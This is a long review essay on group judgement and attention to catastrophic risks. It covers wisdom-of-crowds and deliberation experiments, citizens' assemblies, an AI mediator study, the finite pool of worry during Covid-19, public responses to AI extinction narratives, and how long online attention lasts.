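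Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, studied whether it matters who sees whose answers. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes the experiment in detail. The team recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40. In thirteen networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. In another thirteen, one central person had far more connections than the rest. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone estimated three times. Between estimates, people in the networks saw the average of their neighbours' answers, while a control group of 320 could revise their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

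The equal networks became more accurate. The centralised ones moved toward the central person's estimate, so they improved only when that brought them closer to the correct answer. Becker also argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect the kind of improvement his team found.

The equal networks improved because the people who began with better estimates revised them less. In the model behind the experiment, each person moves some fraction of the way toward the neighbours' average in every round. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and they continue until they agree, the weight of each person's first estimate in the final answer is inversely proportional to that fraction. For example, if the true answer is 100, one person might start at 100 and move a tenth of the way each round, while two others start at 40 and 60 and move halfway. The first person's estimate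 then counts five times as much as each of the others, and the group settles at about 86, compared with a simple average of 67. The real groups revised only twice, so they moved only part of the way toward agreement.

The mechanism depends on accurate people being stubborn. That is a reasonable assumption when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, since someone who has counted carefully has a reason to hold firm. It is less likely to be true in an argument about whether deterrence will last another fifty years, where people may be stubborn because of their ideology or their employer.

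### Small debates inside a large crowd

People in these experiments exchanged only numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk. The researchers asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave them twenty seconds to answer each. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

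Among the 280 groups in which all five members gave usable answers, the average of four group answers had 49.2 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 individual first guesses. On questions that the groups had not discussed, errors fell by less than 3 percent, so second thoughts alone can't explain the improvement. The groups also did not behave as if they had simply averaged their guesses or deferred to the most confident member, because they outperformed all seven rules of this kind that Navajas and colleagues simulated. In a laboratory follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most.

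Debate made the members of each group more alike, as Lorenz and colleagues would expect. But different groups moved in different directions, which increased the variety between groups. Combining people from separate debates therefore gave 26 percent less error on average than combining people from the same ones. This would be expected if errors were less correlated between groups than within them. For catastrophic risks, it suggests asking several panels to deliberate separately before anyone compares their conclusions, because a single international panel would lose that advantage, however good its debate.

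### Why influence sometimes helps and sometimes harms

In the review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) called the concentration of influence the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. However, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the effect of this concentration depends on how the initial guesses are distributed.

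*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for when open discussion improves a group's average estimate. One person often becomes especially influential by being talkative or persuasive. If that person is no more accurate than anyone else, the average moves toward what is in effect a randomly chosen member's estimate. Discussion will then probably make the average more accurate if more than half of the members' estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth, and less accurate if fewer than half are.

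Suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400. Their average is 100, and four of the five are below it. If the true answer is 50, a randomly chosen leader will pull the average toward it four times out of five. If the true answer is 150, a leader will pull the average away from it four times out of five, even though the people and the method of discussion are the same. The rule assumes that groups move a modest distance, since a group that adopted the leader's guess outright could overshoot the true answer.

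Exchanging numerical estimates limits how much any one person can dominate, so its effects should vary less than those of open discussion. Becker and colleagues therefore expect discussion to do better on some questions and worse on others.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested the idea on data from four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. Concentrated influence tended to reduce the group's error when a few guesses were very high, while equal influence did better when the guesses looked more like a bell curve. This is because one absurd guess can ruin an average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made it.

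This reconciles much of the conflict, but it is less useful as advice. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups that repeat a type of task could adjust their structure based on past results. A weather service could do that because it learns every day whether its forecasts were right. A panel on nuclear war could see how its members' estimates were distributed, but it would have no past results to show which side the truth was on.

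### Committed minorities

People who refuse to change their behavior can also influence a group. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face. Each pair earned money if they independently gave it the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

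The confederates converted almost nobody when they made up less than about 25 percent of the group, but at or above that share, most of the group switched. Yang and Sandberg observe that theoretical models also predict such an abrupt change, but that the critical share in other settings needs more research. In Centola and his co-authors' model, the critical share rises as people take more of their past experience into account.

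The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and wanted only to match their partners. A few real questions about catastrophic risk resemble this, such as which vocabulary scientists use or whether laboratories expect one another to report accidents. Nuclear disarmament is different because a state that follows the minority too early may believe it has put itself in danger. The scientists who drew attention to lead pollution and ozone loss were far fewer than a quarter of the population, but they persuaded scientific societies and governments, which then made rules for everyone else. Someone trying to draw attention to a neglected risk may therefore do better to persuade one responsible agency than a quarter of the public. Determined minorities can also block change, including change that would make people safer.

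### Paying people to find people

Yang and Sandberg use the search for ten weather balloons as an example of rapid detection. It also shows how a group can grow to fit its task. On 5 December 2009, DARPA, the American defence research agency, moored the balloons in public places and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

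Pickard and colleagues explain the team's method in *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (2011). The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would receive $2,000, the finder's recruiter $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. Each payment was half the one before, so the total could never exceed $4,000, however long the chain. About 4,400 people joined.

Under the MIT scheme, each new recruit gave the recruiter another chance to earn money. If only the finder had been paid, everyone a searcher told about the search would have become a rival. The team also had to weed out false reports, which it could do because a real balloon stays where it is and other people can see it.

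Detecting an outbreak early has some of these features. Health workers could be paid for reporting cases and for recruiting others to report, and a laboratory could check the samples. But a scheme that rewards people for spotting new dangers might have to pay them for decades in which they found nothing.

### Deliberation on behalf of the future

Accuracy helps little if the people deciding care mostly about the next few years. Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo tested one remedy in a laboratory game in Japan, reported in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Small groups took turns as successive generations, and each could either take more money and leave less to the next or choose a sustainable option. When some participants were assigned only to speak for the future generation, 60 percent of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent when nobody clearly had that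 role.

The improvement is large, and any committee could easily copy the method. The stakes were small, though, and the people who spoke for the future had no voters or employers to satisfy. The experiment also measured only a single choice, so it can't show whether a permanent advocate for the future would still be persuasive after ten years of making the same argument.

Citizens' assemblies apply group deliberation to real policy. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually so that they resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear experts, deliberate over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Unlike laboratory experimenters, organisers seldom have a comparable group that does not deliberate, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the discussion rather than from the choice of evidence or from who was willing to attend.

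Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens discussed climate change in 2017. Eighty percent of members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. This suggests that ordinary people will accept present costs for distant benefits when they have time to consider them, although members paid nothing directly by voting this way. Parliament set up a committee to consider the recommendations, the government published a climate plan in 2019, and a 2021 law set a target of cutting emissions by 51 percent between 2018 and 2030. The assembly was one of several influences on that law. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency has since projected that the country will miss the target.

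President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three at once, and the government weakened or dropped others before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

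The Global Assembly of 2021 was a citizens' assembly for the whole world. Its organisers drew 100 locations by lottery, giving more populous places a higher chance, and local organisations then found candidates nearby. The final 100 members met online for 68 hours with interpreters. They presented early conclusions at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and issued a declaration on the climate and ecological crisis. No government had undertaken to act on it, and the conference's negotiators were free to ignore it. Some of the organisers later founded the Iswe Foundation, which has campaigned for a permanent global assembly with links to the climate conferences, including the one in Brazil in 2025.

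A temporary assembly disbands when someone needs to check whether the government has kept its promises. To address this, the German-speaking community of Belgium set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019, which chooses topics for new assemblies and tracks what happens to their recommendations. The community has fewer than 80,000 people, and its parliament agreed to the arrangement. A global council would need the same agreement from governments that disagree about much else.

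### Artificial mediators

Good facilitators are scarce, and a discussion has to be small for everyone to speak. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could do part of a facilitator's work. They called the model the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question, and the model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chooses one by simulated vote. The members, who never have to talk to one another, then criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it.

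More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, and they preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms and did not simply repeat the majority's view. The effects were similar in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

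The 56 to 44 preference for the machine over the human mediators is modest, and those mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine also did not check whether what people wrote was true, so a group could agree on a well-worded statement based on a shared mistake. This is a new form of the problem that Lorenz and colleagues identified. The machine may be more useful for helping many separate groups deliberate at once, because that would preserve the variety between groups that Navajas and colleagues found valuable. But if one model drafted every group's statement, it could introduce the same bias into all of them.

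### From minutes to decades

Participants in most of these experiments worked for minutes or hours, and even the citizens' assemblies met for only days or weeks in total. The tasks usually had checkable answers. A government may work on a catastrophic risk for forty years without learning whether it judged the risk correctly, and by then the people who made the judgement will have retired. Only the Japanese game involved successors, and it compressed the generations into a series of short decisions.

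States also have reasons to mislead one another. Lorenz and colleagues designed their payments so that nobody could gain by deceiving or outperforming others, but a diplomat may gain from both. We can therefore learn little about debate among delegates with instructions from debate among people who want the right answer, though we may learn something about the scientists who advise those delegates.

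The case for several independent panels seems the most likely to hold at a larger scale, because it rests on arithmetic as well as one experiment, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on how long a panel works or how many people it advises. The warning about false confidence should also apply, and may be stronger for long-term risks, since no result will come along to correct a panel that agrees and is wrong. Giving someone the job of speaking for the future is more speculative, but governments could try it at little cost and compare the decisions of similar committees with and without such a person.

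Equal speaking time, the tipping point and the balloon scheme are harder to transfer because each worked among people who briefly shared a goal, and a committee of rival states may not share one. None of these experiments had a group watch several dangers at once or tested whether it would keep watching after the researchers left.

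## Surveys and social media data on whether one threat displaces another

The spread of Covid-19 in early 2020 let researchers study how a new global danger affects concern about an existing one. Several teams had already surveyed people about climate change and could question them again during the pandemic. Others collected posts from Twitter and Facebook.

Most of these studies tested the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that more concern about one threat leaves less for others. A related hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that more attention to one threat leaves less for others, whether or not worry falls. If worry is finite, people should tell pollsters they are less concerned about climate change during a pandemic. If only attention is finite, they should read and talk about climate change less but answer pollsters much as before, and a government could still appeal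 to their concern later.

### Where the hypothesis came from

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer studied whether people would rather face two unpleasant events on the same day or on separate days. People mostly preferred to spread out serious losses, and Linville and Fischer proposed that our resources for coping with them are limited and take time to recover. The psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea to environmental concern in 1997 and to climate change in 2006. Because people tend to worry most about whatever is immediate, they should worry less about harm that is decades away whenever something more urgent happens.

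The recession that began in 2008 seemed to confirm this. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent in October 2009. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) recount in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* that Whitmarsh and Weber each concluded that the recession had displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this as doubt that the problem was real or severe. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) list similar findings about other shocks in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. For example, anxiety about global warming and about chemical food additives fell after Japan's 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident.

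The evidence from the recession is weaker than its popularity suggests. Congress spent much of 2009 debating limits on emissions, which gave Americans who disliked those limits a new reason to doubt climate change. Pew also questioned different people each time. Doubt doesn't necessarily mean a lack of worry either, since people who have just lost their jobs may tell a pollster that the evidence is thin because they don't want to pay more for petrol.

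### Following the same people through the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues avoided one of these problems by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in the second half of June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer changed detectably on only one of four questions about how serious climate change was. That question asked about seriousness for "you and your family", and the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief rose very slightly on four of five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by people. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid-19. Respondents were almost evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

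Evensen and colleagues suggest that the recession and the pandemic had such different effects because climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by the time of the pandemic. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test unless somebody can say beforehand which threats have become permanent. Their questions also concerned belief more than emotion, and a person can go on believing that a problem is serious while worrying about it less.

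The Norwegian Citizen Panel, a regular web survey, asked "How worried are you about climate change?" Gregersen and colleagues compared the answers that 7,998 people gave in January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, with their answers in January 2021, during one of its waves. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, across everyone who answered in each year, including people who took part only once. The fall was clear among people born before 1980 but too small to distinguish from zero among younger people.

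If worry about Covid-19 had displaced worry about climate change, the people most worried about the virus should have lost the most worry about climate change. Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship among the 2,065 people who answered questions about both. Younger people, whose climate worry held up, were also no less worried about infection than most older people.

This evidence is not decisive. Few of these Norwegians were very worried about catching the virus, so that worry may have been too weak to displace worry about climate change. The panel measured it only once, ten months into the pandemic, when people may have grown numb to the news. The analysis also left out worries about jobs or isolation, which could have displaced worry about climate change instead. Whatever caused the dip, it did not last. In the second half of 2021, worry about climate change reached record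 levels in several countries, including Norway.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested both hypotheses in the United States, Italy and China. Between December 2019 and August 2020 they gathered about 20,000 survey responses, mostly from repeated surveys, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The surveys measured how much attention people paid to various threats and how much they worried about them. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. In the team's early results, terrorism followed the same pattern as climate change, which suggests that the finding does not depend on people seeing a link between climate change and pandemics.

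Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber was on the team, and the result is more credible because it weakens her own hypothesis.

These studies compare periods of time, so anything else that changed in 2020 could have affected the answers. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) cites an experiment that avoids this problem. Berazneva and colleagues gave young American adults accurate information about the pandemic's effects on health and the economy in their states. The information did not reduce their concern about the environment.

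### When worry about one threat goes with worry about another

Some researchers have found that people who worry more about one threat also tend to worry more about another, contrary to the idea of a finite pool of worry. In Sisco and colleagues' data, worry about Covid-19 and worry about climate change rose and fell together, and people's belief that the two were related did not fully explain why. Stefkovics and Hortay reported that fear of Covid-19 reinforced beliefs about climate change in 28 European countries. The two worries also had a weak positive correlation in the Norwegian panel in January 2021.

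A positive correlation across people is not good evidence against a finite pool, though, because some people may have bigger pools than others. Suppose that before the pandemic Anne had 4 units of worry and Bjørn had 8, all about climate change. Anne then shifts 1 unit to Covid-19 and Bjørn shifts 2, which leaves them with 3 and 6 units for climate change. Bjørn worries more than Anne about both threats, so the correlation is positive, even though all the worry about the virus came out of worry about the climate. Researchers can detect this only by following individuals over time. The Norwegian study did so and found that people who worried more about infection had not lost more worry about climate change, so its result is better evidence than the positive correlations.

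Experiments give better evidence that worry can spread from one danger to another. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short news story about someone's death. The readers then gave higher estimates of how many people die from other causes, including causes that had little in common with the one in the story. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, meaning that a bad mood produced by one danger affects how a person judges other dangers.

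Ann Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, found signs of both displacement and spread in one experiment. In April 2020 they randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to a short survey about either climate change or the coronavirus. For 800 of them, the last question listed six kinds of research the government might fund, three for each threat, and asked which they supported. On average, people who had just answered questions about climate change picked 1.00 climate items and 1.45 pandemic items, while people who had answered questions about the virus picked 0.61 and 1.72.

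A few minutes of thinking about one threat changed what people wanted to fund, but without a neutral group we can't tell whether thinking about the virus lowered support for climate research or thinking about climate change raised it. People who supported more research on one threat also tended to support more on the other, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for their politics. Ann Bostrom and colleagues take this as a sign that people who want governments to deal with one common danger want them to deal with others too. The correlation may partly reflect the survey's format, since some people tick more boxes than others in any list.

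### What happened to posts

In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent as Covid-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires and droughts set records, and then dropped again.

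Evensen and colleagues found a similar fall in a set of almost 124 million tweets from the UK region. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of them from March 2019 to February 2020, but in only 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. The added tweets about the virus explain little of the fall, because tweets containing "covid" were about 1.5 percent of the total and would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143 percent. People must have been tweeting much less about the climate, or more than twice as much about everything else.

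Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, looked at whether the number of climate tweets moved with the pandemic from day to day. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. People posted fewer of them when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, even after Smirnov and Hsieh allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and politics. The tweets also expressed less fear and anger at those times, and the researchers took this as support for a finite pool of worry.

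Their follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and used three standard word lists to measure emotion. Again, posts about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in 2021 and 2022, plausibly because vaccination and familiarity made surges less frightening. Yet there were even fewer climate tweets in 2021 than in 2020, so something besides daily case numbers may have kept people from tweeting about climate change.

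### Why the surveys and the posts disagree

Surveys mostly found that worry about climate change held steady, whereas Smirnov and Hsieh found that it fell in people's posts. Part of the explanation is that people post more when there are events to post about. In 2019 schoolchildren were striking over the climate and Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement, was blocking streets. Lockdowns then stopped most gatherings, so people had less to share, whatever they felt. The brief recovery on Facebook during the autumn wildfires also suggests that events drive posting.

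The change in tone is harder to explain away, but it could come from a change in who was posting. Suppose frightened campaigners write 60 of every 100 climate tweets and calmer people write the other 40. If the pandemic keeps the campaigners busy and they tweet half as much, 30 of the remaining 70 tweets, or 43 percent, will be fearful. A word count would show a fall in fear, although nobody had become less afraid. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time, as the panel surveys followed the same people.

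Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they may hide a real loss of worry. Respondents can rate every threat as very serious without having to choose between them, and a question about climate change reminds them of it. Someone who hasn't thought about the subject for six months may still tell a pollster that they are very worried. A survey therefore measures the concern people express when asked, while a count of posts measures what they bring up unprompted. News coverage depends instead on what editors choose to print in limited space, so it can collapse while readers' concern stays the same.

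Polls that ask for the most urgent problem make people rank their concerns. The share of Americans who named war fell between 1959 and 1965, but this is better evidence that other problems drew attention away from war than that they made people worry about it less.

The pandemic studies support a finite pool of attention fairly well, but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is mixed, and the effects are small in surveys that follow the same people over time. These findings may not hold for more severe shocks. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, reports that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. Climate change was also already familiar by 2020 and had an active movement campaigning on it, so concern about a newer or more obscure danger might not hold up as well.

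### Extinction stories and present harms from AI

Critics of AI companies have argued that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June.

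Participants read five headlines with short introductions, taken from real news stories and rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times*. Each group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. A dash marks a rating that Hoes and Gilardi do not report for that study.

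| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, as one would expect. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the lower three rows should be negative. The only negative number is a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms in May. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing so many makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce it. June is stronger evidence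 because it had more people and each of them rated every statement, while in May each person rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. People could also rate everything as important, so the ratings test whether worry is finite but not whether attention is. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but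 the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

Making people more concerned about extinction does not necessarily make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Extinction scored lowest overall, although 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

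In this kind of test, some theme has to come last even if every message would move people to act. Participants also only said which message would be more likely to move them, and nobody counted the petitions they signed. The test therefore shows that extinction is a weaker theme than jobs, but it does not show that messages about extinction fail to move people.

The claim about mobilisation rests instead on polls and search data. In polls, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and the figure has held steady. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority, but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues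 admit that search figures are volatile and a limited guide to lasting mobilisation, and that they have no direct experimental evidence for the psychological causes they propose, such as a reluctance to think about death.

Their results resemble those of the pandemic studies in one respect. People express concern when a pollster asks about AI, but in Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, they ranked its use below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This does not clearly conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction stories change what people believe about AI, because people can believe something is dangerous without searching for information about it or campaigning about it.

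Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children in the hope of getting rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. In their plan, concern about present harms would help the long-term cause instead of competing with it. They acknowledge that governments might stop at something narrower, like an age limit for chatbots.

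### Ministers' time and budgets

All these studies concern the public, but governments make most decisions about catastrophic risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts their finding with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance plans can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because a plan can omit a problem even if everyone who wrote it worries about that problem.

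Time is more strictly limited than worry. A survey respondent can give both climate change and a pandemic the highest score, but a minister can't spend the same hour on hospital beds and emissions. Heads of government handle issues one at a time, so a crisis can push other subjects off their agenda even if nobody worries less about them. Specialised agencies may carry on unless the crisis also takes their staff or money.

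Money is less strictly limited, since a government can borrow to deal with a new threat without cutting what it spends on an old one. In 2020 Ann Bostrom and colleagues wrote that governments had begun to cut their budgets for other global risks, including climate change, as the economic damage from the pandemic became clear. Their survey of internet users could not test that claim or show how long any cuts lasted. Researchers would need to compare ministers' diaries, cabinet agendas, staff numbers and spending from before and after the pandemic began.

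Steady public worry may put little pressure on ministers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public gives an issue low priority, officials and organised interests mostly determine the policy. A minister can postpone action with few political consequences if voters call a problem very serious but rarely bring it up. British respondents in June 2020 were about as convinced as ever that climate change was serious, but the survey didn't measure how much time the cabinet gave to it that month.

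## Records of how long attention and memory last

Most of the pandemic surveys followed people for a year or two. Researchers need longer records to find out whether a society can pay attention to a danger for decades, and some have found them among traces that people left for other reasons. These traces range from a single day of voting on a news site to nine centuries of village-building in the Czech lands.

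### Hours, days and a few long exceptions

On digg.com, a website popular in the 2000s, users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, counted the votes for 1,110 stories minute by minute for a day after each reached the front page. They describe the growth of a story's votes as

N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) N_{t−1}

Here N_t is the number of votes after t minutes, and X_t is a random number for how strongly the existing audience draws in more people during that minute. The novelty factor r_t starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0. While r_t is high, votes come in faster as the total grows, and as r_t shrinks, the total levels off.

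The novelty factor was close to e^(−0.4 t^0.4), a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. Wu and Huberman give its half-life as 69 minutes, but they unusually define half-life as the time by which half of the total area under the curve has accumulated. By their formula, the factor itself falls by half in about four minutes and by almost nine-tenths in 69.

Some of that speed came from the website. A story spent only an hour or two on the front page before newer ones replaced it, so many readers may have stopped voting because they no longer saw it. Wu and Huberman accept that the speed depends on the medium, but they also call the shape of the curve universal, which data from one site can't establish. Companies have reasons to keep showing new material. Castaldo and colleagues report that YouTube's developers regard fresh videos as extremely important to the product, and another team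 found that two-thirds of the suggestions attached to a video had changed within two days.

Interest in disasters usually lasts only a little longer. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, tracked visits to Wikipedia articles about air crashes, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish, for 50 days after the peak. Visits fell steeply for about 3 to 10 days, then more slowly, and then settled at a low level. In English, peak visits rose with the death toll for crashes that killed more than about 40 people, but a higher death toll did not make the steep decline last longer. With deaths held equal, a crash involving a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many English-language visits as one involving an African airline.

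Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *Hurricanes and hashtags*, found similarly brief attention to hurricanes in a tenth of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. They counted how often people used each hurricane's hashtag in the year after the storm. For a typical storm, 90 percent of those uses came within one to four days. Reaching 90 percent took 15 days for Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas in 2017, and 175 days for Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico a few weeks later.

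Hurricane Maria killed more than 3,000 people and destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid. Its hashtag had the lowest peak of the eight most damaging storms, perhaps partly because 95 percent of the cell towers were down, but people kept posting for months as the crisis continued. This suggests that attention can last as long as the harm does. Lasting attention may matter less than a sharp peak, though, since victims of Harvey and Irma received more money, and sooner, than victims of Maria. Arnold and colleagues did not test whether the difference in attention caused the difference in aid.

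Dangers that develop slowly attract less attention from the start. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of American television news, which estimated that a famine would have to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Attention to a fast-moving danger can also fade too soon. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* cites research showing that discussion of Covid-19 on Twitter peaked in late January 2020 and then collapsed. It had returned much more strongly by the time the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March.

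Public attention may also move on faster than it used to. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019) used about 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most used hashtags in each hour. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found similar trends in cinema tickets, Google searches and phrases in books, but not in Wikipedia or scientific papers. They attribute the trends to a growing volume of material competing for the same limited time. Many popular hashtags are about entertainment, so we can't conclude that the public now loses interest in serious dangers sooner. But campaigners who rely on a burst of publicity probably have less time to use it.

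### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described a slower pattern in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on the environmental movement. He thought that many domestic problems go through the same five stages. At first a problem may be severe, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic event then leads the public to discover it, and people are confident that they can solve it quickly. They then learn how much money a solution would take, and that people who benefit from the way things are would have to make sacrifices. Interest declines as they become discouraged or bored, or as another issue draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments created in the enthusiastic period often survive.

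Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course when most people are not suffering from it, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and when it is not exciting to watch. Climate change met all three conditions for many years, and nuclear arsenals do in peacetime.

The online data fit the outline of Downs's cycle fairly well, with attention rising suddenly, falling, and settling at a low level. But the data do not support his explanation of the fall. Readers lost interest in air crashes within about a week, long before most could have learned what safer flying would cost, and nobody was asking them for a sacrifice. If novelty alone can produce such a curve, the curve is weak evidence that the public lost interest because it learned what solving the problem would cost.

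American concern about nuclear war also matches the outline, with a peak around 1959, a steep decline by 1965 and a revival in the 1980s. But the decline seems to have had a different cause. In Boyer's account, people relaxed because the test ban gave an impression of progress. Worry about climate change fits less well, because it fell during the recession of 2008 and 2009 but then recovered, reaching record levels in several countries in 2021.

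Downs also gave no length for any stage and allowed for revivals in the last one, so almost any rise and fall in attention can count as support for his cycle. The cycle is more useful as a reminder that enthusiasm is brief and that agencies founded during it can outlast it.

### What leaders and experts rank first

Specialists' attention might be steadier than that of visitors to a news site. The World Economic Forum surveys experts and leaders about global risks and publishes a ranking of the risks each January. Until 2021 it asked how likely each risk was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

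| Edition | Most likely | Greatest impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | Extreme weather | Weapons of mass destruction |
| 2020 | Extreme weather | Failure of climate action |
| 2021 | Extreme weather | Infectious diseases |

More recent editions ask how severe each risk will be over different periods.

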